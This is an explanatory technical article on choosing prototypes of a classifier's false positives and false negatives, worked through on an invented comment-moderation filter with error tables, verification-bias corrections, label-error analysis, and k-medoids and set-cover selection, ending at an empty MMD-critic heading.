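# Using prototypes of a classifier's errors to anticipate its false positives and false negatives

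## What an error prototype is and what it is meant to tell you

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Its mistakes often have something in common. An *error prototype* is a real input that the classifier got wrong, chosen because it resembles many other inputs it got wrong. A handful of prototypes are meant to help readers learn what sort of input to be careful with. A single accuracy figure can't provide this information, and few people would extract it from a list of several hundred mistakes.

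The technique combines two lines of research. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers look for small sets of examples that can represent a large dataset. Researchers who study how people use automated advice want to know what a person must understand about a system's failures to overrule it at the right moments.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, and compare it with a threshold. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, audited several systems for moderating online comments, including ShieldGemma and Perspective API. ShieldGemma, a model from Google, takes a text and a written policy and outputs the probability that the text violates the policy. A probability above 0.5 counts as a violation. For Perspective API, an older scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, Chance and Chang put the threshold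 at 0.7. Whoever runs a classifier can change its threshold. Raising it means that fewer harmless comments are flagged by mistake, but more abusive ones are missed.

To have numbers to work with, take an invented abuse filter for comments. Its developers test it on a *held-out set*, meaning labelled data that played no part in training. The set holds 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them abusive and 9,000 harmless. Each comment ends up in one of four cells:

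| Invented filter | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 840 true positives | 160 false negatives | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 270 false positives | 8,730 true negatives | 9,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the filter flagged the comment. A *false positive* is a harmless comment that it flagged, and a *false negative* is an abusive comment that it let through. People often confuse the two. *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors* (Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman) tested three ways of displaying errors on users with different levels of expertise, and found that users mainly struggled to distinguish the actual class from the predicted one. The symmetry of grids like the one above made the confusion worse. For moderation, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) uses the more intuitive terms *over-moderation* for blocking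 legitimate speech and *under-moderation* for leaving harmful speech up.

In this grid, *precision*, the share of flagged comments that are abusive, is 840 / (840 + 270), or about 76%. *Recall*, the share of abusive comments that the filter flags, is 840 / (840 + 160), or 84%. Accuracy, the share of all comments that the filter classifies correctly, is 95.7%. That sounds better than it is, because a filter that never flagged anything would score 90% on the same data.

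None of these figures gives any idea which comments go wrong. Suppose, then, that the developers read all 430 errors, sort them by kind, and count how many comments of each kind the test set contained. For the false positives they get this:

| Harmless comments (invented filter) | Wrongly flagged | All harmless comments of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting someone else's abuse | 120 | 300 |
| Friendly swearing | 90 | 900 |
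| Medical terms | 30 | 40 |
| Scattered, no common kind | 30 | 7,760 |
| Total | 270 | 9,000 |

And for the false negatives:

| Abusive comments (invented filter) | Missed | All abusive comments of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| Coded insults | 70 | 100 |
| Sarcasm | 50 | 150 |
| Minority dialect | 10 | 20 |
| Scattered, no common kind | 30 | 730 |
| Total | 160 | 1,000 |

The right-hand columns matter as much as the error counts. Friendly swearing produces three times as many false positives as medical terms do, but the filter correctly classifies nine in ten comments with friendly swearing and misclassifies three in four comments with medical terms.

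Several of these rows match errors found in real moderation services. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services. The services over-moderated counter-speech, which often repeats the language of the hate it answers, and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. All five under-moderated hate expressed in coded language. The dialect row shows a different error from the one in published research. The invented filter misses abuse written in a dialect, whereas earlier research that Hartmann and colleagues review found that classifiers flag African-American English too often.

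### Embeddings, prototypes and criticisms

Choosing an error that resembles many others requires a way to measure resemblance. The usual way is to compare *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers computed so that similar inputs get similar lists. If e(x) is the embedding of comment x, the distance between comments x and x′ can be the Euclidean distance ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖. With a good embedding, two comments that quote a threat in order to report it can lie close together even if they share almost no words.

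Such a distance can be computed in more than one way, and the choice affects what it measures. In their survey of explanation by example, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) note that distances between raw inputs describe the data and reveal little about the classifier. Distances in the classifier's last hidden layer, the final set of numbers it computes before its output, also reflect its learned behaviour. In either case, a person reading the resulting examples does not see the numbers being compared.

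A *prototype* is an example that represents many others. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists a real training sample, the average of a class and a vector learned during training as things the term can refer to. Only a real example works for showing errors to people, because they can't read the average of two hundred comments. The statisticians Jacob Bien and Robert Tibshirani, in an abstract on the Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models* page, describe prototypes as a minimal subset of samples that gives a "condensed view" of a dataset, short enough to show to a domain specialist.

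Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes alone are rarely sufficient, and paired them with *criticisms*, examples that the current prototypes represent badly. Suppose the invented filter's false positives have two prototypes, one comment quoting abuse and one affectionate insult between friends. A wrongly flagged question about a urological symptom would make a good criticism because it resembles neither. The question would stop being a criticism if a medical prototype were added, so the label depends on which prototypes are already on the list and how long the list is allowed to be.

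Error prototypes are prototypes of the misclassified inputs alone. Poché and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to pick prototypes of the whole dataset first and then see which of them the model gets wrong. That works for common kinds of input but can easily miss rare ones. Harmless comments with medical terms make up only 40 of the invented test set's 10,000 comments, so a short list drawn from the whole set would probably contain none of them. They make up 30 of the 270 false positives, or one in nine, so a short list drawn from those has a fair chance of including one. The drawback of looking only at errors is that the list leaves out similar inputs that the classifier got right.

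### Three things called prototype explanations

Papers use "prototype" and "explanation" together to describe at least three setups, and the person looking at them has to do something different in each.

One use of prototypes is the summary just described, in which a few examples represent a dataset or the classifier's errors on it. People study the summary to learn how the classifier behaves in general, typically before they use it. Summaries of errors are the main subject here.

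Another approach shows similar past cases beside a single prediction. For example, when a filter flags a comment, the user judging it sees the nearest labelled comments, which may support the flag or cast doubt on it. These cases change with every input and need not represent anything beyond that input. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI systems to end users, distinguishes similar examples, which share features with the input whatever their predicted class, from typical examples, which share its predicted class but may look quite different.

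Some networks classify an input by comparing it with prototypes, which are reference points learned in training, so the prototypes are part of how the network reaches any answer, correct or not. A paper can have "prototype" in its title without offering any explanation. Le and colleagues examined 101 papers on prototype methods in medical imaging and found that only 26 offer explicit explanations based on cases or image parts. Four of those 26 test whether the explanations are faithful to what the model does.

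Authors do not always separate the three roles, sometimes with reason. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) introduces prototype-based explanations as a way to justify one decision by pointing to representative training cases, then discusses Kim and colleagues' method for summarising a whole dataset under the same heading. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) uses prototypes to decide which neighbours a user should see beside a prediction. In *Classification by Set Cover* (2009), people read a small set of prototypes to understand the data, and a program uses the same set to classify new points by the nearest member. Evidence that a set works well in one role is not evidence that it works well in the others. For example, a set that classifies accurately may still give readers the wrong idea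 of where errors occur.

### The inference and its three conditions

Someone who reads an error prototype is supposed to infer that the classifier may also get similar inputs wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a classifier's *error boundary* as a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each input according to whether the classifier's output for it is correct. A user's *mental model* is the user's own version of that function, built from whatever features of the input the user can see. Where the two disagree, the user either accepts a wrong output or overrides a right one. Error prototypes are meant to bring the mental model closer to the error boundary with very few examples.

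A person looking at a prototype may not share the model's notion of similarity. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the colour makes them similar when the model's measure of similarity depends on shape. Bansal and colleagues observed a similar mistake in a game where an automated adviser called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Participants earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. In one run, Marvin failed on every small circle. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, but kept accepting bad advice about small blue ones. The worker concluded that colour was irrelevant only after several more losses. Bansal and colleagues call the belief that Marvin fails only on small red circles over-fitted, and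 the opposite mistake, distrusting Marvin on every small shape, over-generalised.

Text has many more features that could explain an error than coloured shapes do. A reader shown a harmless comment that the invented filter flagged because the comment quoted an insult might blame the particular insult, the angry tone or the length of the comment, and miss the quotation marks. *Measuring User’s Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, 2026) provides some evidence of this tendency, reporting that users of a speech translator built their picture of its errors primarily from surface-level cues.

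An error prototype is useful only if the classifier has a **raised error rate on similar inputs**. A classifier can make one mistake and still handle almost everything similar correctly. The invented filter's scattered false positives amount to 30 errors in 7,760 harmless comments, fewer than one in 250, so a prototype taken from that row would warn users needlessly. A warning about quoted abuse would be justified, because the filter makes 120 errors in 300 such comments. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) stress that a model that "often" fails on some kind of input need not always fail on it. They also point out that errors scattered over many small types are too numerous to remember and too specific to be of much use.

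How high an error rate has to be to matter depends on the stakes. In their own analysis, Stringham and colleagues set the threshold at one wrong answer in three, but they allowed that in medical diagnosis one in four may already deserve a warning. Quoted abuse meets the one-in-three threshold (120 wrong, 180 right) and friendly swearing does not (90 wrong, 810 right), although friendly swearing is the second-largest source of false positives. The prototypes alone don't show whether a group meets the threshold. Someone also has to count the correct decisions and calculate the *group error rate*, the share of all inputs in a group that the classifier gets wrong.

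Even with a carefully measured error rate, the user can't be sure whether the classifier is right in a particular case. Bansal and colleagues call an error boundary stochastic when no available description cleanly separates the failures from the successes. The cause may lie in the classifier or the task, or the person may be unable to see the difference because inputs that look identical to a human differ in features that only the machine receives.

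Using error prototypes to anticipate errors assumes that future inputs will resemble the test set the prototypes came from. The end users whom Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues interviewed worried about differences between the two. Error rates vary by chance from one dataset to the next, and they shift systematically when data quality drops. A larger class also produces more false negatives even at a constant error rate. If abuse on the invented filter's website doubled with no change in its character, the 160 missed comments would become about 320. If the abusers switched to new code words, the old prototypes of coded insults might no longer resemble anything users see.

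The classifier can change as well. Chance and Chang did their audit while platforms were leaving Perspective API, which is being deprecated, for language models that apply a written policy. In principle, that switch makes every error prototype collected from Perspective out of date, but the weakness on reclaimed slurs carried over. Chance and Chang tested four purpose-built moderation systems and four general-purpose models, with Perspective as a baseline, on 300 posts containing slurs that members of the targeted communities had annotated as reclaimed or derogatory. No system reliably agreed with the annotators, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. A platform making the switch could therefore keep reclaimed slurs on its list of likely errors, but it would have to test the new system on labelled comments to find out which other entries still belong there.

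## Collecting the false positives and false negatives

Developers choose prototypes from a list of the classifier's errors, so anything that distorts the list also distorts the prototypes. The list has to come from held-out data because training pushes the classifier towards the right answers on its training examples, and the few it still gets wrong are a poor guide to the errors it will make on new inputs. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested algorithms that search for groups of similar errors, and ran them on a held-out test set.

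Setting data aside is not always enough, because the test data can still contain copies of training examples. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a standard benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages for sorting documents by type. At least 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Some pairs were two scans of one page, and others were the same form or circular letter with different details filled in. After they corrected the wrong labels, leaving out those test pages lowered the measured accuracy of their 13 retrained models by 0.9 to 3.1 points. Comment sections have near-duplicates too, such as an insult that hundreds of accounts paste with only the name changed. If copies are in both the training and the test data, the filter will probably catch the test copies, so pasted abuse will look like a solved problem even if the filter would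 miss a newly worded insult.

### Two separate lists

People can learn which flags to doubt by studying a filter's false positives, but they need to study its false negatives to learn which unflagged comments deserve a second look. Mixing the two in one list would also risk the confusion about the direction of errors that Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues saw in 10 of their 18 participants.

False positives and false negatives also differ in content. *An Explainability-Driven Analysis of Harmful Content Detection* (2026) describes a classifier's errors on 4,000 online comments. The false positives were mostly strongly worded political or emotional comments that contained no harassment. The false negatives were indirectly hostile, in ways that depended on rhetoric or context. In one of the datasets that Hartmann and colleagues used, words such as "gay", "disabled" and "hindu" contributed most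 to the false positives. Johnson and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by giving each algorithm examples of only one true class at a time, so every error in a run was a miss of that class.

Comparing the raw counts of false positives and false negatives can be misleading. The classifier tested on 4,000 comments made 118 false positives and 120 false negatives, but the test set held 3,684 harmless comments and only 316 toxic ones. The classifier therefore wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless comments and missed 38% of the toxic ones. This is a strong bias towards missing abuse, although the paper takes the similar counts as a sign that the classifier is biased neither way. *Beyond Hate* (2026) compares the two rates instead, and notes that models with similar accuracy can have very different proportions of each error. For the invented filter, the false positive rate is 3% and the false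 negative rate is 16%.

### Verification bias

The developers of the invented filter know about all 430 errors because they have labels for all 10,000 comments. A website in daily operation usually has labels only for comments that someone had a reason to check. Moderators who review everything the filter flags will read 1,110 comments and find all 270 false positives, but none of the 160 false negatives, which are among the 8,890 unflagged comments. If they check unflagged comments at random, about one in 56 will be a false negative, so finding ten takes about 556 labels.

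*Verification bias*, a term from medicine, is the distortion that arises when a classifier's output influences which cases get checked. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) works through the example of a heart scan given to 2,688 patients. Only 471 had the invasive test that settles the diagnosis, 30% of those with a positive scan and 3.5% of those with a negative one. Among these 471, the scan appears to detect 97.5% of disease. Scaling the results for the positive and negative groups up to each group's full size lowers the figure to 81.9%. This correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, being ill didn't affect the chance of being verified. A method without that assumption gives 71.2%. The estimates are fragile because only 44 patients with a negative scan were verified, five of whom were ill.

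Random selection removes the need for the assumption. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, recommend checking every positive and a random sample of the negatives, then weighting each sampled case by the number of cases it represents. Suppose the invented filter's moderators find 840 true positives among the flagged comments and ten misses in a random sample of 556 of the 8,890 unflagged ones. Each miss represents 8,890 / 556, or about 16, so the filter missed about 160 comments in all and its recall is 840 / 1,000, or 84%. If the moderators pooled everything they had read without weighting it, they would calculate a recall of 840 / 850, or 99%. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, unweighted pooling overstated recall by 12.9 percentage points on average.

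Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of chance variation. A sample of 556 could easily contain four misses, giving a recall estimate of 93%, or sixteen, giving 77%. Tang and colleagues saw the same kind of variation with an algorithm for detecting breast cancer recurrences in medical records. The algorithm actually found 63% of recurrences within three years, but in repeated trials that checked 125 of the negatives, the estimates mostly fell between 45% and 87%.

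### Random, score-weighted and complaint-driven samples

Since random checks turn up so few misses, it is tempting to look where the classifier was least sure. Suppose that the invented filter flags comments scoring above 0.5, that 890 of the unflagged comments score between 0.3 and 0.5, and that half of the misses are among them. The moderators could then spend half of their 556 labels on that band:

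| Invented filter, unflagged comments | Score 0.3 to 0.5 | Score below 0.3 | Misses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 890 comments, 80 misses | 8,000 comments, 80 misses | 160 |
| Random sample | 56 labels, 5 misses | 500 labels, 5 misses | 10 |
| Half the labels in each band | 278 labels, 25 misses | 278 labels, 3 misses | 28 |

The score-weighted sample finds nearly three times as many misses, but about nine in ten of them come from the upper band, which contains only half of all misses. Prototypes chosen from the 28 without weights would therefore show mostly near misses. Weights correct the proportions, since each find in the upper band represents about 3 misses and each find in the lower band about 29. But they don't make the estimated total more precise. In this example the standard error is about 49 misses for either sample, because the estimate depends heavily on three comments.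 Tang and colleagues also found little benefit from concentrating their checks on high-risk patients, which reduced the typical error by about 4% in favourable simulations and did not reduce it consistently in the cancer data.

The picture-sharing platform Pinterest uses score-weighted sampling every day to measure how much of what people view breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, which keeps items with very low scores from dropping out. The analysis then divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection. Pinterest counts views, while the invented filter's developers count comments. This choice also affects error lists, because a missed insult that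 50,000 people read is one error in a list of comments but 50,000 in a list of views.

Complaints are easy to collect and a good source of examples, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common a kind of error is. Nobody knows the chance that a given error will lead to a complaint, so the counts cannot be reweighted to estimate the true rates. Dobi and colleagues note that many harms go under-reported, that people do not report content they went looking for, and that rare violations produce too few reports to track. Across Pinterest's policies, measured violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. The invented filter's largest group of misses, coded insults, would probably be under-represented in a list built from complaints because outsiders are not supposed to recognise them. Basketball has a similar problem. According to *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026),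 reviewers of the last two minutes of NBA games check every called foul but choose which uncalled plays to examine by how much they seemed to matter.

### Wrong labels that look like errors

Some apparent errors are correct predictions on mislabelled examples. Suppose that 1% of the 9,000 harmless labels in the invented test set are wrong, so that 90 abusive comments are labelled "harmless". The filter flags 84% of abusive comments, so about 76 of these will count as false positives, which is 28% of the 270. If 1% of the 1,000 abusive labels are also wrong, ten harmless comments are labelled "abusive". The filter lets nearly all of them through, which accounts for about 6% of the 160 apparent false negatives. Label mistakes make up a larger share of the false positives here because the harmless class is nine times as large.

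The problem grows as classifiers improve, because a perfect classifier's error list would contain only label mistakes. The document benchmark that Larson and Leach audited is approaching that point. The best reported model disagrees with 1.2% of the benchmark's labels, while about 10.5% of the labels are wrong.

Test labels are unreliable, and Northcutt and colleagues showed in 2021 that correcting them can change how models rank. Larson and Leach's audit was more thorough than most. Seven student volunteers inspected all 400,000 documents over about two years. The label error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. About half of the wrong labels were on documents that fit none of the 16 categories. An earlier audit by the same group, based on a sample of 16,000, found a slightly lower error rate.

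For abusive language, the error rate depends heavily on who decides what counts as a mistake. In *Digital Guardians* (2025), four experienced annotators relabelled 91 reader comments from German newspapers. Individually, they disagreed with 16 to 26 of the existing labels (18% to 29%), but all four agreed that a label was wrong in only five cases (5%). They also marked 18 to 45 comments as impossible to judge without more context. Adding context can raise the error rate substantially. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports error rates of 23.3% to 48.7% in three datasets after relabelling posts with information about the individuals who wrote them. Those rates aren't comparable to the rates from ordinary audits, which check whether the label fits the text alone.

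For prototypes, the share of labeling mistakes among the apparent errors matters most, and it can be far higher than the share in the whole test set. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, had two researchers read the 597 posts, out of 1,922, that their classifier seemed to get wrong. The researchers judged the labels of 335 (56%) to be problematic. Leaving those posts out raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. This improvement is biased in the classifier's favor, because the researchers re-examined only the disagreements and didn't look for wrong labels that the classifier happened to match. Eilertsen and colleagues also accept that some of the 335 may be legitimate differences of opinion. Still, anyone picking a prototype straight from the 597 would have had at best an even chance of choosing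 an undisputed error. It is therefore worth rereading the labels of the apparent errors before choosing prototypes, even if nobody goes on to repair the dataset.

### Borderline and confident errors

Moving the threshold changes which comments are errors. If the invented filter's operators lower it from 0.5 to 0.3, the filter will also flag the 890 comments that score between those values, 80 of them abusive and 810 harmless. False negatives fall from 160 to 80, and false positives rise from 270 to 1,080. The old false positives remain but make up only a quarter of the new list, so prototypes chosen at the old threshold may represent it badly. Users do not always expect this trade-off. One participant in the study by Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues chose a high threshold believing it would prevent both kinds of error.

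A *borderline error* has a score close to the threshold, as when a harmless comment scores 0.52. A *confident error* has a score far on the wrong side, as when a harmless comment scores 0.97. Small changes to the threshold create and remove borderline errors, and people who can see the score have some warning of them even without a prototype. Prototypes are more useful for confident errors, because the score wrongly suggests that the classification is reliable.

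Confident errors are also a natural place to look for wrong labels. Confident learning, an automated method, searches for labels that contradict a model's predicted probabilities. It works when label mistakes are rare, but Larson and Leach found that it fails when they are frequent and follow a pattern. Of the documents wrongly labelled as letters that they could assign to another category, 84% were memos. A model trained on such labels learns to classify those memos as letters with high confidence. Its prediction then matches the wrong label, so the mistake never appears on the error list.

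### When abuse is rare

Test sets often contain a larger share of abuse than the website they stand for. Suppose abuse makes up 10% of the invented test set but only 1% of the comments on the live site, and that the filter's two error rates stay the same. Among 10,000 live comments, 9,900 are harmless and 100 abusive:

| Invented filter, per 10,000 comments | 10% abusive | 1% abusive |
|---|---|---|
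| False positives (3% of harmless comments) | 270 | 297 |
| False negatives (16% of abusive comments) | 160 | 16 |
| Precision | 76% | 22% |

False negatives drop from 37% of all errors on the test set to 5% on the site. Moderators who learned from the test set that three in four flags are right will find that nearly four in five are wrong on the site, with the same filter. A short list of prototypes that follows the test set's proportions would give false negatives far more space than their share of errors on the site justifies. That should be a deliberate choice, and it may still be the right one if a missed threat does much more damage than a wrongly hidden joke.

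Rarity also makes false negatives harder to collect and labelling mistakes more damaging. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when one item in a thousand breaks a rule, a labeller who wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless items produces about as many false detections as real ones. On the invented site, finding ten misses by random checks would now take about 6,000 labels instead of 556, and that labeller would also mistake about six harmless comments for misses.

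## Choosing a few errors to represent the rest

The invented filter's developers now have a list of 270 false positives and a list of 160 false negatives, and want about five prototypes from each. The comments they get depend on how they turn comments into numbers, how they measure distance, which selection rule they apply and how many prototypes they keep. The selection rules have been studied the most mathematically, but no rule can compensate if the numbers for unrelated errors are close together.

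### Turning errors into numbers

Raw features are the values recorded for each input, such as a comment's word counts, length and share of capital letters. They are awkward to compare because, as Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) point out in *Alike Parts*, a distance on raw features has to handle mixed data types and differences of scale. For example, if length in characters and share of capitals enter the same Euclidean distance, a difference of 50 characters outweighs any possible difference in capitals.

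The classifier's own embedding avoids this, because training has already determined which differences matter to the output. Xplique's *MMDCritic*, a software tool for selecting prototypes, lets users choose which layer of the network to use when comparing inputs. In most networks the score is a simple function of the last hidden layer, so inputs with similar scores are alike there in at least one respect, even if they received those scores for different reasons. A medical question and a quoted threat that both score 0.97 may therefore lie close together in that layer, and close to real abuse. An earlier layer usually preserves more of the difference between them.

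A general embedding comes from a model trained on other data. The usual choice for images is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) follows earlier work in using it to look for groups of errors. Such an embedding probably groups images in ways people recognise, but it contains no information about the classifier. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) argues that CLIP may also be unsuitable for data very different from its training data, or for other kinds of data such as audio. It instead uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, to group errors with similar origins in the training data.

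When a classifier is built from many decision trees, the trees can be used to measure the distance between inputs. Each tree in a random forest sorts an input into one of its end points, or leaves. The *proximity* of two inputs is the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf, and the distance is one minus the proximity. In an example from Karolczak's *Explainable AI*, two inputs that share a leaf in two of three trees are 1/3 apart. Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016) list the advantages of proximity in *Tree Space Prototypes*: it handles categories and missing values, rescaling a feature doesn't change it, and features that matter little to the prediction have little effect on the distance.

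The evidence for tree-based distance is favourable but mixed. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) classified new inputs by their nearest prototype and found that tree-based proximities worked better than Euclidean distance, with one exception among its datasets and methods. On a small dataset of glass types, however, Tan and colleagues' method classified only 35% to 47% of test cases correctly, compared with 56% for ordinary k-medoids.

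Developers can also change what goes into an embedding. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for examining the errors of object detectors, joins the embedding of a detected object to that of its surroundings. The invented filter's developers could likewise join a comment's embedding to that of the post it replies to, which might help separate banter from insults. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts each class's average embedding from the embeddings of its images, so that groups reflect the setting more than the main object. This helps only when a list mixes several classes, because subtracting the same average from every item in a list of false positives leaves the Euclidean distances between them unchanged.

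The choice of embedding can change the prototypes completely. Take five invented false positives. A, B and C quote someone else's abuse, while D and E are friendly swearing. A and D are about football, and the other three are about politics. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose each embedding is a single number:

| Invented false positive | Embedding that captures who is insulting whom | Embedding that captures topic |
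|---|---|---|
| A: quoted abuse, football | 0 | 0 |
| B: quoted abuse, politics | 1 | 10 |
| C: quoted abuse, politics | 2 | 11 |
| D: friendly swearing, football | 10 | 1 |
| E: friendly swearing, politics | 11 | 12 |

If we choose one prototype per cluster in the middle column, we get a quotation and an example of friendly swearing. If we do the same in the right-hand column, we could get A and C, which are both quotations. Someone who read only those two would learn nothing about friendly swearing and might conclude that the filter has trouble with football and politics.

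### Measuring distance

Euclidean distance is the default for embeddings, but several selection rules accept any table of pairwise distances. In *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) compared handwritten digits using a distance unaffected by the thickness and slant of the strokes. They compared 1,708 proteins, which have no natural coordinates, by counting the short sequences that two proteins share. A similar count of shared letter sequences would group the variants of a pasted insult, but it would separate two coded insults that have no words in common.

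### k-medoids

The k-medoids method selects the k errors that minimise the total distance from every error to its nearest selected one. For a set of prototypes P, it minimises

f(P) = Σᵢ min over p in P of d(xᵢ, p).

The selected errors are the *medoids*. They are real data points, unlike the averages that the better-known k-means method produces.

A single medoid is a compromise between all the errors, including those it resembles least. With errors at 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11, k-medoids picks 2, which has the lowest total distance, 2 + 1 + 0 + 8 + 9 = 20. The comment at 1 looks more typical of its cluster, but it is farther from the two distant errors, so its total is 1 + 0 + 1 + 9 + 10 = 21.

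*Accelerating Machine Learning Algorithms with Adaptive Sampling* (2023) describes the standard algorithm, Partitioning Around Medoids (PAM), which works in two stages. The BUILD stage adds medoids one at a time, each time choosing the point that lowers the total most. The SWAP stage then exchanges medoids for other points until no exchange lowers the total further. For two medoids in the example, BUILD takes 2 and then 10 (11 would do equally well), one from each cluster, for a total of 4. SWAP then replaces 2 with 1, the middle point of the left cluster, which lowers the total to 3.

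PAM becomes slow on large datasets, so researchers have developed faster methods. *Faster k-Medoids Clustering* (2018) makes the SWAP calculation roughly k times faster by rearranging it, with exactly the same result. *BanditPAM++* (2023) speeds up PAM further by estimating the effect of swaps, and returns the same medoids with high probability. Some methods that need less computation give worse results, as *BanditPAM* (2020) found when it compared several of them on handwritten digits. Speed would matter for a platform with 100,000 errors, which form about five billion pairs, but not for the invented filter, whose 270 false positives form only 36,315.

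The sum in the objective can include weights. Developers who found their false negatives by score-weighted sampling should multiply each comment's distance by the number of misses that the comment represents.

Every error adds to the total distance that k-medoids minimizes, so scattered errors can pull medoids away from the common kinds. *VISLIX* avoids this with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions and labels isolated points as noise. Developers could run it first and then take one medoid from each dense region. Errors can also lie close together but have different causes. Karolczak and Stefanowski add a term to the k-medoids objective to promote prototypes that differ in the features behind the classifier's decision. In tests on six datasets, the extra term did not make the prototypes worse at reproducing the classifier's predictions.

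### Set cover

Bien and Tibshirani start from a different idea of what a prototype should do. They draw a ball of radius ε around each candidate and say that the prototype *covers* the points inside. A good set of prototypes for a class covers many points of that class and few points of other classes, and it is small. The method minimises

Σᵢ ξᵢ + Σᵢ ηᵢ + λ × (number of prototypes).

Here ξᵢ is 1 if no prototype of its own class covers point i, and 0 otherwise. ηᵢ is the number of prototypes of other classes that cover the point, so a point covered by two of them counts twice. λ is the penalty for adding a prototype.

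Finding the best solution is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Bien and Tibshirani preferred a greedy method, which adds one prototype at a time and never removes any. The gain from a candidate is the number of points of its class that it newly covers, minus the number of points of other classes in its ball, minus λ. The method stops when no candidate has a positive gain. An exact solution may also be practical for lists of a few hundred errors, because *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that solvers for such problems have become at least a thousand times faster since the early 2000s.

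In the five-error example with ε = 1.5 and λ = 0.2, the greedy method first picks 1, because its ball covers 0, 1 and 2. It then picks 10 or 11 and stops. The number of prototypes, two, follows from ε and λ, so the user doesn't specify it.

Bien and Tibshirani designed the method to summarise the classes of a dataset, so applying it to errors is an adaptation. The errors become one class, the correctly handled inputs become the other, and the method selects prototypes only for the errors. A prototype then incurs a penalty for every correctly handled input in its neighbourhood. If three correctly handled comments lie between 10 and 11, the ball around 10 contains two errors and three correct decisions. Its gain is 2 − 3 − 0.2 = −1.2, so the method leaves that cluster without a prototype. The k-medoids result would not change, because k-medoids uses only the errors.

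A one-for-one penalty is strict, because it rejects every neighbourhood in which the classifier is right at least half the time. A second adaptation multiplies the number of correct decisions by a weight w, so a neighbourhood with e errors and c correct decisions has the gain e − w × c − λ. If λ is small, the gain is positive when e / c exceeds w, so w sets the lowest acceptable error-ratio, which is Stringham and colleagues' term for the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. The developers set w = t / (1 − t) to require a group error rate above t. For example, a threshold of one in three gives w = 1/2.

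Suppose, unrealistically, that each kind of comment in the invented test set has its own ball that fits it exactly. For false positives, the correct decisions are harmless comments that the filter let through. For false negatives, they are abusive comments that it flagged.

| Invented filter, one ball per kind | Errors | Correct | Gain before λ, w = 1 | Gain before λ, w = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
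| Quoting someone else's abuse | 120 | 180 | −60 | 30 |
| Friendly swearing | 90 | 810 | −720 | −315 |
| Medical terms | 30 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Coded insults | 70 | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Sarcasm | 50 | 100 | −50 | 0 |
| Minority dialect | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

At w = 1, only medical terms and coded insults get a prototype. At w = 1/2, quoted abuse and minority dialect also get one, and sarcasm is exactly at the threshold. Friendly swearing gets none at either setting, although it causes a third of the false positives.

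The value of λ also affects how many prototypes the method keeps. Bien and Tibshirani usually set it to 1/n, where n is the number of data points, so that it only breaks ties. On 7,291 handwritten digits, their most accurate solution kept 3,372 prototypes, of which the last 2,914 covered nothing new but themselves. When Tan and colleagues applied the method to a diabetes dataset, the most accurate version kept all 461 training points. When the method is applied to errors, a small λ would give an isolated mistake its own prototype whenever no correctly handled input lay nearby. A λ above 1 prevents this, and λ = 5 requires each prototype to gain more than five errors after the penalty. That would also remove minority dialect from the list, so choosing a high λ means choosing to leave out small groups.

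With a fixed radius, varied kinds of error get more prototypes than uniform ones. In the digit experiment, Bien and Tibshirani's method kept 493 of 1,194 zeros but only 7 of 1,005 ones, because people write ones in much the same way. On an error list, friendly swearing in many wordings could take several places, while a copy-pasted insult would take only one. This helps show the variety of errors, but the number of prototypes is a poor guide to how common each kind of error is.

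### MMD-critic

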